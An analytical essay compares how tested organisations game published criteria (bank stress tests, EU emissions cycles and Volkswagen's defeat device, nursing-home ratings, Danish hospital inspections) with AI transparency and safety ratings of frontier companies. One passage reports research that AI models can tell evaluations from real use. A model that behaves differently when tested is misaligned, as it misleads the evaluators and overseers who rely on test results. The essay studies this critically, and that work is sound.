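Each year the Federal Reserve will now invite comments on its scenarios and any material changes to its models before it runs the stress test. It will also average each bank's results over two years, waiting until 2028 so that the average includes only models the public has had a chance to discuss. Bao (2026) adds in the Chinese-language report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the board expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

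The change is partly about fairness. Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, complained of "limited transparency, unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of a real appeals process, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). A bank that must raise billions of dollars because of a formula would want to check it. Bowman also argued that companies should face clearly stated rules, according to RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025). Supporters also expected public feedback to improve the models, according to a board member's statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025). That is plausible, since outsiders could have told Fannie Mae's regulator that its equations were out of date, although the difficulty in that case was getting the regulator to act.

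Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the rules, had already set out his objections in October 2025 in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He expected banks to game the test by buying assets whose risks the published models underestimate and by making temporary changes that look good on the day of the test. He also expected the yearly consultation to slow improvements to the test. He thought banks would complain about the parts of a model that made them hold too much capital but not about the parts that let them hold too little, so each round of comments would push requirements down.

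Two of his other objections matter even if no bank games the tests. Banks that can run the official model may stop investing in their own, producing what he calls a "model monoculture" in which everyone misses the same risk. Disclosure is also hard to reverse, because the banks would still have known the models even if the comments had persuaded the board that publishing them was a mistake.

Barr's largest figure measures the effect of milder models, which the board could have adopted without publishing them. He calculated that three of the new models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The board expected changes to another model, which forecasts banks' income, to offset most of that increase. Barr doubted this because the income model would rely on the banks' own estimates, which they would have a reason to inflate. The board has since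 opened a separate consultation on how to model part of that income.

Nobody can yet say who is right. In February 2026 the board kept the old buffers in force while it finished the reform. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, took this as a sign that the tests were already stagnating, but a one-year delay during a reform is weak evidence of permanent stagnation.

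In June's stress test, the banks' capital fell by less than in any year since 2020, according to Campbell (2026) in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The board had published the scenarios for comment beforehand, which gave banks a chance to game the test, but they had less reason to because their capital buffers were frozen regardless of the result. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that one Federal Reserve official acknowledged the danger of early publication but thought the frozen buffers reduced it for that year. Barr had also described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards, and a mild scenario would produce the same result without gaming.

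Better evidence will come once the buffers depend on published models, because researchers could then check whether banks have moved towards assets that the official model treats as safer than the banks' own models do. A fall in required capital alone wouldn't show this, because the models, the scenarios and the averaging have all changed at the same time.

Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official whom Bao quotes, would stop using the stress test to set capital requirements and keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses. An AI evaluator could similarly publish a stable scorecard for comparing companies and run separate, ungraded tests for new dangers. The comparison with banks is limited because a bank can save a great deal of money by exploiting a stress test, while an AI company usually gains much less from a slightly better grade. But the Federal Reserve can inspect a bank's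 books, so a bank has to rearrange its real assets to fool the test, while an AI company may only have to write a more favorable answer.

### Driving cycles and driving on roads

Until 2017, a new car's official fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions in Europe came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle, and carmakers knew exactly how their cars would be driven in it. The car ran on rollers in a warm laboratory for just under 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of about 34 kilometres an hour, with gentle acceleration. Regulators had barely changed the test since the 1990s, but much more had come to depend on the results. Many countries had begun to tax cars according to their official emissions, and from 2012 the European Union phased in limits on the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with fines for exceeding them.

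*From Laboratory to Road*, a series by the research group the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared official fuel-consumption figures with fuel records from drivers and leasing companies. Cars used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. Air conditioning and motorway driving could produce a gap without any gaming, but drivers already used both in 2001, so they can't easily explain why the gap grew nearly fivefold.

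Carmakers could legally widen the gap between laboratory and road results by testing a car with its battery fully charged, taping over the seams between body panels, or choosing tyres with unusually low rolling resistance. Some of the growing gap also came from real improvements aimed at an unrealistic test. For example, a system that switches the engine off when the car stops saves fuel on the road, but it saves more in a laboratory test where the car stands still for about a quarter of the time.

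In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee used fuel records from Dutch drivers and found that gaming rose steeply as the policies became stricter. They then simulated the car market and found that, on balance, gaming made car buyers better off, including those it fooled.

Car buyers can gain when a carmaker games a fuel test. Suppose a carmaker has to reduce a car's official fuel use by 10%. Improving the engineering would add €600 to the cost of each car and save the buyer €400 in fuel. Preparing the car for the test would add only €50 but save no fuel. If competition forces the carmaker to pass on its costs, the buyer of the gamed car pays €550 less, loses €400 in fuel savings and gains €150 overall. The misleading figure will also lead some buyers to choose the wrong car, which reduces the gain, but Reynaert and Sallee found that lower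 prices usually outweighed this loss. The extra emissions harm other people, most of whom had no part in the sale.

This suggests that customers may not punish AI companies for cosmetic compliance. A customer who wants a cheap and capable model may benefit if the company skips an expensive safety practice, because the worst risks fall mainly on other people.

Carmakers also had to limit nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software in about 11 million diesel cars that made the emission controls work properly only during laboratory tests. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the problem by measuring emissions from cars as they drove on ordinary roads.

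In September 2017 the European Union began requiring on-road emissions tests for new models. Carmakers still knew the rules, including the permitted temperatures and the mix of town and motorway driving, but they couldn't predict the exact traffic conditions. Roadside sensors later measured far less nitrogen oxide from diesel cars approved under the road test than from those approved shortly before it. The Volkswagen scandal, which brought prosecutions and frightened the industry, probably contributed to the reduction.

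Regulators introduced a longer and faster laboratory cycle in 2017, but they set no limit on carbon dioxide in the road test. The gap between laboratory and real-world carbon dioxide emissions shrank at first and then began to grow again. In Germany, it rose from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to about 14% for those registered in 2022, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation. The same carmakers faced both reforms at almost the same time, and the road test seems to have had the more lasting effect.

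AI benchmarks have a similar problem, because their fixed tasks may look little like ordinary use, and a model may notice the difference. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance. A model can do this without anyone deliberately programming it to, unlike Volkswagen's cars. Evaluators could test models in the products people use, with tasks drawn from real work. Exhaust can be measured during everyday driving, but this approach wouldn't suit every AI danger, because evaluators can't wait for a real attempt to build a biological weapon.

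### Star ratings for American nursing homes

Since 2008 the American government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars and published both the ratings and the formula. The overall rating starts with the results of unannounced inspections, which state officials carry out about once a year. A home can gain or lose stars for its staffing and for "quality measures", such as how many residents have serious falls. In the early years, homes reported their own staffing and quality figures.

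Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016) estimated in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings* that one-star nursing homes typically lost 8% of their market share after public star ratings appeared, while five-star homes gained more than 6%.

By early 2015 about four in five nursing homes had four or five stars for their quality measures. The government then made the standard stricter, and the proportion fell to about half. Inspection ratings didn't show a similar rise, but they couldn't have, because the government awards those stars on a curve. The best 10% of homes in a state get five stars and the worst 20% get one, however good or bad they all are. So the difference between the two trends doesn't prove that homes were inflating their figures, since care might have improved.

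Comparing two records of the same event gives more convincing evidence. When a nursing home resident breaks a hip and goes to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) found about 150,000 serious falls in these bills between 2011 and 2015. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them. Some of the omissions were surely mistakes by busy staff, but mistakes affect the ratings in the same way as deliberate omissions. A home that recorded its falls carefully could look more dangerous than one that didn't.

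Staffing figures had a similar weakness. Homes used to report how many staff they employed in the two weeks before an inspection. In 2018 the government switched to payroll records, which cover every day and which auditors can check. A Kaiser Health News analysis found that seven in ten homes had fewer staff than they had reported under the old method, by an average of 12%.

One published exemption seems to have affected which diagnoses nursing homes record. Homes lose points in their ratings for giving residents antipsychotic drugs, which some use to keep people with dementia quiet, but residents with schizophrenia don't count. In 2021 the health department's inspector general reported that almost a third of the long-stay residents recorded as having schizophrenia had no Medicare claims for treating it. A false diagnosis improves the home's score, while the resident may keep getting a harmful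 drug. In 2023 the government began to audit these diagnoses and cut the ratings of homes that had got them wrong.

Inspections come about once a year, so nursing homes know roughly when to expect one, though not the exact date. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, used payroll records to show that staffing rose around the time of an inspection and fell again afterwards. Inspectors therefore see slightly better staffing than residents usually get. Still, a home has to pay for the extra nurses, and residents get some benefit from the temporary increase.

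This case is probably the closest to the ratings of AI companies, because so much of the evidence comes from the company being rated. It also shows that even a good outcome measure, such as the number of serious falls, becomes unreliable when the home does the counting. The same problem arises when an AI company reports how many dangerous requests its safeguards failed to stop. Evaluators need an equivalent of the hospital bill, a record that someone else creates for a different reason. Examples include a customer's complaint or a report from an outside security researcher.

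### Announced and unannounced visits to Danish hospitals

Denmark is the only one of these cases with a randomised experiment. From 2009 to 2015, all Danish public hospitals had to take part in a national accreditation programme. *Accreditation as a management tool*, a survey of Danish hospital managers, explains that the programme began with 104 standards and was cut to 82 in 2012. Hospitals could pass, pass with comments or fail. Inspectors announced their visits in advance, and critics suspected that hospitals were putting on a performance for them.

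Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) tested that suspicion in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*. They invited every public hospital in the country, and 23 agreed: three university hospitals, five psychiatric hospitals and 15 general hospitals. They randomly assigned 12 to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. Inspectors used a shortened version of the national standards with 113 indicators. The researchers expected less compliance at the hospitals that had no warning, as the trial's registration confirms (Veeva, *unannounced periodic surveys on public hospitals*).

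Across more than 16,000 individual checks in the trial by Ehlers and colleagues, the rates of non-compliance found in surprise and announced visits differed by only 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points either way. There was also no significant difference on the standards most critical to patient safety. Surprise visits may have had a small effect that the trial missed, but a large one is unlikely.

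The trial varied only whether hospitals knew the inspection date in advance. Both groups had worked under the national standards for years, so the result doesn't establish whether publishing those standards had improved care or taught hospitals what to show inspectors. Hospitals that had learned to keep the right documents ready all year would do equally well with or without a warning.

There are other possible explanations. All the hospitals had volunteered, so those in the unannounced group knew that a visit might come, and the hospitals that refused may have had more to hide. Many standards may also be hard to meet at the last minute, since a hospital can't easily train its whole staff or rewrite last year's patient records in a week.

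*Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, a plan for an Australian study, notes that the Danish trial didn't examine hospitals' safety culture. Hospitals might behave better throughout the year if they always expect a visit, and a trial of a single round of visits would miss this. Many accreditors evidently believe in visits with little or no notice. The main American accreditation body has made unannounced visits since 2006, and Australia made short notice compulsory after a trial in 2017.

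The result fits the expectation that surprise inspections would make little difference for AI companies judged mainly on documents. They could matter more for measures a company can put in place for just a week, such as extra staff watching for misuse, much as nursing homes bring in more nurses around an inspection.

### Realism, data and updating

The table compares the tests on three points that seem to explain more than publication alone.

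| Test | Did it resemble real use? | Who supplied the data? | Did anyone update it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Partly, but with a mild slump and no new loans | The companies | No |
| Federal Reserve stress test | An imaginary recession applied to real assets | The banks, whose books examiners can inspect | Scenarios yearly, and material model changes now only after public comment |
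| European carbon dioxide test | Poorly | Laboratory tests that carmakers arranged | Once in about 20 years |
| European nitrogen oxide test since 2017 | Fairly well, on real roads | Measuring equipment on the car | Yes, with tighter limits later |
| Nursing-home quality measures | Yes, they count events in residents' lives | The homes | Yes, with stricter thresholds |
| Danish hospital visits | Yes, inspectors visited working hospitals | Inspectors | Yes, in 2012 |

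Updating a test can improve it for a while without removing the reason it failed. The new laboratory cycle brought official carbon dioxide figures closer to real-world emissions, but the gap then began to grow again. Stricter thresholds reduced the number of nursing homes with high scores, but the homes still reported their own residents' falls. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the exception, because their test failed mainly from neglect, and newer data would have fixed much of the problem.

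Measuring real outcomes doesn't help much if the tested company controls the data. Nursing home ratings relied on the homes' own reports, which left out two fifths of serious falls. Staffing data became more accurate when it came from payroll records instead of the homes' own forms, although the homes knew as much about the criteria as before. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat also found that changing who chose and paid pollution auditors changed what they reported.

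The AI Safety Index is weak on realism, relies too much on data supplied by the companies, and reuses most of its questions in each new edition. The evidence from cars and nursing homes suggests that replacing some of the survey answers with records that companies don't control would do more good than rewriting or hiding the questions.

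## The Foundation Model Transparency Index from 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest record of AI companies' scores on published criteria. Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies three times on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Like the nursing-home ratings, the Index relies heavily on what companies write about themselves. This is less of a flaw here because the researchers are grading disclosure.

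### What earns a point

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2023) sets out 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-two cover what goes into a model, such as training data, the wages of people who prepare that data, and computing power. Thirty-three cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and the safeguards against them. The other 35 cover what happens after release, such as how the company enforces its rules for users and how many people the model affects.

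A company earns a point by stating the information explicitly and in public. It generally also earns the point by saying that it doesn't do something, such as collect feedback from users. The researchers marked generously, usually rounding half-points up. They scored only disclosure, regardless of whether the practice disclosed was good or bad. A company that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour would get the point for wages, while one that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not.

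For the 2023 edition, the researchers searched for public information about ten companies. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and then settled their disagreements, and the companies had two weeks to object to the scores. From 2024, the researchers asked each company to write a report addressing all 100 indicators. After seeing its provisional score, a company could dispute it by email or video call and publish more information to gain a point.

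In 2025, companies clarified or changed their answers on about 19 indicators each at this stage, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, gained 19 points. Letting companies revise their answers after seeing their scores would ruin most tests, but it suits one whose purpose is to get information published.

### The rise from 37 to 58

The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), came out in May 2024, seven months after the first. It used the same 100 indicators and the same standard for awarding points. The average score rose from 37 to 58 and the top score from 54 to 85. All eight companies scored in both editions improved, by an average of 19 points.

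Most of the rise came from the new reports. On average, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to their scores. Without that information, the average would have been about 44, seven points higher than in 2023.

Some of those seven points probably came from information that was already public in 2023 but that the researchers hadn't found. Companies know their own documents better than outsiders do. In 2025, the researchers used an AI agent to check their searches on six companies, and it found relevant material they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. They had no such help in 2023, so they probably scored some companies too low.

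The 14-point gain in transparency is real, but publishing the criteria may not have been enough to produce it. Companies could read the indicators from October 2023, but most of the new information came out only after the researchers asked for reports that winter. This is weak evidence that publication alone does little, because companies had only a few months to change their disclosure policies. The six companies new to the Index in 2024 scored only about a point lower than the eight returning ones, which also suggests that the request for a report mattered more than an earlier public grade.

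The researchers assessed the same model in both editions for three companies. AI21 Labs' score for Jurassic-2 rose from 25 to 75, so all 50 points came from better documentation of a model it had already built. OpenAI gained one point for GPT-4 by explaining that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

Much of the new information was easy to give. The largest share concerned the people who prepare training data, and several companies said that they hadn't used outside workers for this. The average score on data labour rose from 17% to 50%, but it was only 36% excluding those companies. Bommasani and colleagues also describe disclosing usage policies as "a relatively light lift", since a company only has to say whether it has a policy and how it enforces it. Scores on policies about how models should behave rose from 23% to 69%.

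Disclosures about computing power were more impressive. Six companies gave new information about how much computing power they had used for training, four about energy use and two about carbon emissions. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, reported training its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days and using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Collecting those figures took work, and a competitor might find them useful.

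Companies still disclosed much less about subjects that could bring lawsuits or reveal weaknesses. The score for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. No company disclosed how many people its model affected. Twelve of the 14 companies described their models' risks, but only five earned the point for rigorously testing for unintended harms such as bias, and only four for testing for deliberate misuse.

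When the researchers asked about the gaps, some companies cited trade secrets or legal risk. Others didn't have the information, or had it but struggled to get lawyers, engineers and executives to agree on releasing it. Published criteria can help with the last problem by giving staff who favour disclosure a specific request to take to their managers.

The 2024 scores may still make some companies look more transparent than they are, because each company chose which of its models the researchers would assess. The researchers asked for the most important one, judged by its cost, abilities and effect on society, but couldn't check whether a company had instead picked the model it had already written the most about.

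### The fall to 41

The average score fell to 41 in December 2025, and Stanford HAI announced the result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The real decline is harder to measure than the headline suggests, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed most of the questions and several of the companies it scored.

The table shows the nine companies that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025.

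| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Average of these nine | | 55 | 49 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

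The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost six points on average, while the average for the whole Index fell by 17. Nearly two thirds of the overall fall therefore came from changes in which companies the researchers scored. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The five entrants that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024 and included that year's top scorer, the open research project BigCode with its partners Hugging Face and ServiceNow.

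Harder indicators account for some of the remaining six points. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 36 were revised and 55 were new. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A few indicators became easier to meet. For example, companies had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data instead of every source.

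Wan and colleagues didn't rescore the 2024 reports on the 2025 questions, so nobody knows how much the revision lowered scores. But the new questions were clearly answerable, since IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16. The other seven companies' scores fell by an average of 15 points.

Mistral's 37-point fall is the hardest to interpret. In 2024 the company wrote its own report about Mistral 7B, which anyone could download. It wrote no report in 2025, and the researchers assessed Mistral Medium 3, which isn't available for download. These two changes would probably have lowered its score even if the company had become no more secretive about any particular model.

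Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in both years, so a missing report can't explain their falls of 29 and 14 points. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and didn't disclose which behaviours the model should avoid, though it had done so for Llama 2. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power and gave much less detail about how it enforced its usage rules. Some of the lost points must reflect the new questions, but both companies also disclosed less information.

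AI21 Labs is the clearest case of a company withholding information it had previously disclosed. In 2024 it reported that training Jurassic-2 had taken 6 × 10²³ calculations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and had produced 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its newer model, Jamba 1.6, although the researchers still asked for all three. It instead referred readers to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. Both models were trained on a mixture of Nvidia and Google chips, and the 2024 disclosure had shown that the company could produce the figures even for such a mixture.

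AI21 Labs' old figures are still public, but information about last year's model becomes less useful once customers move to a new one. A company that volunteers a figure once hasn't promised to keep updating it. AI21 Labs still had the third-highest score in 2025, so the loss of information is easy to miss in the ranking.

Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted (74%) wrote reports. In 2025, seven of 23 (30%) did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. The researchers scored six companies anyway because of their importance, but Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score, so refusing to take part can be a way to avoid a bad grade.

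### Five large companies in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46, well below the top three companies and well above the bottom three. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

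That would fit the economic theory of announced tests, in which companies take whatever steps burden them less than the embarrassment of failing. The five did slightly better than other companies on topics such as usage policies, which a large legal department can write, and considerably worse on training data and computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators.

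But the companies could have ended up in the middle without thinking about their rank. They compete with one another and have similar legal worries, especially about copyright, so they may want to keep the same secrets. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates their answers. Meta also fits the explanation badly, because it fell from first to last among the six companies scored in every edition. Without the four newcomers, Meta would have been second from the bottom of the table. A better test would be whether companies with low provisional scores work harder to improve them than companies already in the middle.

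The value of a high score to a company probably depends on its customers. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it and may want to know how the developer made it. Some companies told the researchers in 2024 that they took part because customers were asking for this kind of information. In 2025, the four business-focused companies averaged 68, compared with 30 for seven that served both businesses and consumers. But Amazon, the fourth business-focused company, scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee a high score.

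The leaders may also disclose more because they spent less on their models and so have less to lose by telling competitors how they built them. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer estimated $7 million to $8 million for its own. The models thought to have used the most computing power come from the companies that disclose the least about it.

In 2025 the researchers gave companies an example of a good answer to each question, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples. This imitation did little harm because IBM still had to supply its own figures, but it would be a warning sign on a test of safety practices. IBM has a partnership with the Stanford centre that runs the Index. The researchers say this didn't affect the scores, and readers can check the published reports.

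The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. This may be because a company can disclose things that no outsider could find, or because secretive companies are less likely to volunteer. To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators based on inherently public information, such as a list of changes to the model. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is proportionally much smaller, so writing the report probably does raise a company's score. The ranking therefore partly measures how much time a company's staff gave to the questionnaire.

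The same figures make the overall decline look milder. The 2024 average of 58 covered only companies that had written reports, and the average for such companies in 2025 was 54, despite harder questions. But the companies that still volunteered in 2025 were probably keener on transparency.

### More disclosure without more safety

The Transparency Index is meant to improve companies' documentation, so a company that publishes its energy use has done what that indicator was meant to encourage. It would be a mistake to treat the company's score as a measure of safety, because the Index is not one of the ratings that try to judge safety practices.

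In its answer about risk evaluation, IBM reported how well its model handled seven kinds of harmful content, with scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on a scale where higher is better. Under the Index's rules, it could have earned the same point by reporting scores of 0.2. Publishing the scores is still useful because customers and researchers can then judge the model for themselves, which the Index doesn't do for them.

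Companies also disclosed much less about results than about intentions. In 2025, nine of the 13 listed the risks they had considered while developing their models. Only four published the results of risk tests when they released them, and only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

Protection against model theft is one of the few safety practices on which the Index seems to have prompted new disclosures. Wan and colleagues cite research on 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models from theft. At the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with prompting some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies aren't the same, so the figures don't measure a trend, and the descriptions don't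 show that any model became harder to steal. Still, having to describe a company's defences may help an employee notice that one is missing.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A journal article by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) covers the 2025 edition. Scores may rise in the next edition, because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers had already matched some of their questions to the official template. If scores rise for training data but stay flat for subjects the law doesn't cover, such as how many people use a model, the law will be a more likely cause than the Index.

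## Safety ratings of frontier AI companies compared with their conduct

Safety ratings, unlike transparency ratings, can rise without any improvement in what they measure, because a company can write a better safety framework without becoming safer. Raters have published detailed criteria for these frameworks since 2024, and the leading companies' frameworks have become more complete. But four of those companies have also weakened what was probably their most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

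### SaferAI's scores for twelve safety frameworks

The most detailed criteria come from the French non-profit SaferAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, the passages behind it, their reasoning and advice on how to improve, so a company that wants a higher score has very clear instructions for getting one.

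The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who makes and checks the decisions. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a decent but incomplete treatment and 100% for an exemplary one, with firm promises scoring higher than vague ones.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that AI companies don't yet meet, so a score of 18% doesn't mean a company does 18% of what it reasonably could.

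A company that copied the best treatment of each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. It could copy the provisions for a risk committee from G42, an Emirati company, for emergency drills from the chipmaker Nvidia, and for board oversight from Naver, a South Korean company that scored only 10% overall. Stelling and colleagues suggest that many low scores reflect companies' choices rather than the limits of what they can promise. That seems right, but copying all of those passages into a framework would take much less time than running the drills.

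SaferAI's researchers scored whether a commitment was present because the frameworks don't reveal how good it is. They could check whether a company had set a level of danger at which it would act, but not whether the level was low enough to catch a dangerous model before release. To judge that, they would have needed internal documents and data on how well the company's safeguards work. Anthropic, for example, scored 75% for external audit because it promised a roughly yearly outside review, which covers whether the company follows its own procedures but not whether those procedures reduce risk.

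Scoring companies only on their frameworks can also change their ranking. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on everything a company had published. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, partly because some companies publish far more than others. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% by this method. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated companies on a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

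G42 came third, with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, the rater, had helped G42 write its framework. This may be the best evidence here that companies can raise their scores by knowing what a rater wants, but it isn't evidence of what G42 does. Stelling and colleagues also found that 16 of the 65 top scores went to companies other than the five with the most capable models. They note that smaller developers may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

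### Promises that changed from "will" to "may"

SaferAI published an early round of these ratings in July 2025, which received some press coverage, including Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Two companies then revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were still working, so the researchers could see whether the new versions moved towards the criteria. The table lists some of the changes that lowered the companies' scores.

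| Company | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | It "may" show outside experts fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | It will update its safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough) using attack tests and new threat models | It "may" update the safety case if it thinks this necessary |
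| Google DeepMind | A danger level for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example | The same level, with no number |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing about using competitors' risks to justify a release | It can justify a release by showing that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models |

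xAI's overall score fell from 18% in July to 16% in the later study, and Google DeepMind stayed at 20%. A fall of two points is close to noise, because Anthropic also lost a point over those months without issuing a new version of its policy. Still, xAI published its revision about five weeks after the ratings came out, and it removed things that SaferAI awards points for. It may have finished most of the text before July. Either way, it didn't take much of the advice.

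Neither revision proves that conduct got worse. A company could tighten its internal practice while simplifying the public document, or drop a promise because it found the promise badly designed. Stelling and colleagues accept both possibilities and mainly criticize the two companies for not explaining the changes.

The evidence about xAI's conduct is more direct. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of the model and its tests), although it had promised to share its evaluation results. Its draft framework had included specific danger levels, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, released a month after the model, had no such levels.

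The other frameworks are also often vague, especially about the most important decisions. Most companies write that they "may consider" pausing, or will do so "as appropriate", and OpenAI's leaders keep the right to accept any remaining risk. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside testers write.

Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because nobody knows exactly which safeguards future models will need. A company that writes "may" could also be more honest than one that writes "will" and doesn't mean it. SaferAI's scoring gives the second company more points, and SaferAI can't deduct them until somebody catches the company breaking its word.

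### What the 2026 frameworks added

The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks, which follow SaferAI's criteria, have risen. The table compares them with the grades for Current Harms, the closest thing the Index has to an outcome measure. The earlier grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | Safety Frameworks, July 2025 | Safety Frameworks, July 2026 | Current Harms, July 2025 | Current Harms, July 2026 |
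|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B- | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D+ | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D | D- |

Five of the seven companies got a better grade for their frameworks, and only one got a better grade for current harms. These grades suggest that the documents improved, but they don't show that conduct deteriorated, because the institute added two indicators to Current Harms in 2026, on major incidents and on military use. Reviewers marked companies down over lawsuits about users' suicides, a $375 million jury finding against Meta on children's safety, and reports that xAI's Grok had generated sexual images of minors. Such incidents are worth counting, but reviewers didn't count them in the same way in 2025.

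The framework grades are also less reliable than they look. OpenAI's grade rose from a C to a C+, although in both editions the experts graded a framework that OpenAI last updated in April 2025. Either they considered other evidence or they graded slightly more leniently the second time. A one-step rise is therefore very weak evidence that a framework improved, though Google DeepMind's two-step rise is somewhat stronger.

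Judging by their newer frameworks, companies seem to have moved towards the criteria mainly where adding a sentence or two was enough. In SaferAI's study, nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. By April 2026, Google DeepMind had written that it would keep assessing whether other areas of severe risk existed. Meta, which had already done better than most on studying threats, described exercises to find out whether new abilities create new dangers. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's policies still set out no specific measures for finding new kinds of risk before release. OpenAI's first framework included a team effort to do this, and its current one doesn't.

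Companies changed less where a criterion required numbers or gave someone veto power. Reviewers complained in 2026, as they had in earlier editions, that few danger levels are quantitative. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement. They also objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, which SaferAI had scored at 90% as an advisory committee.

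### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Index has now appeared four times, and no company has received an overall grade above a C+.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
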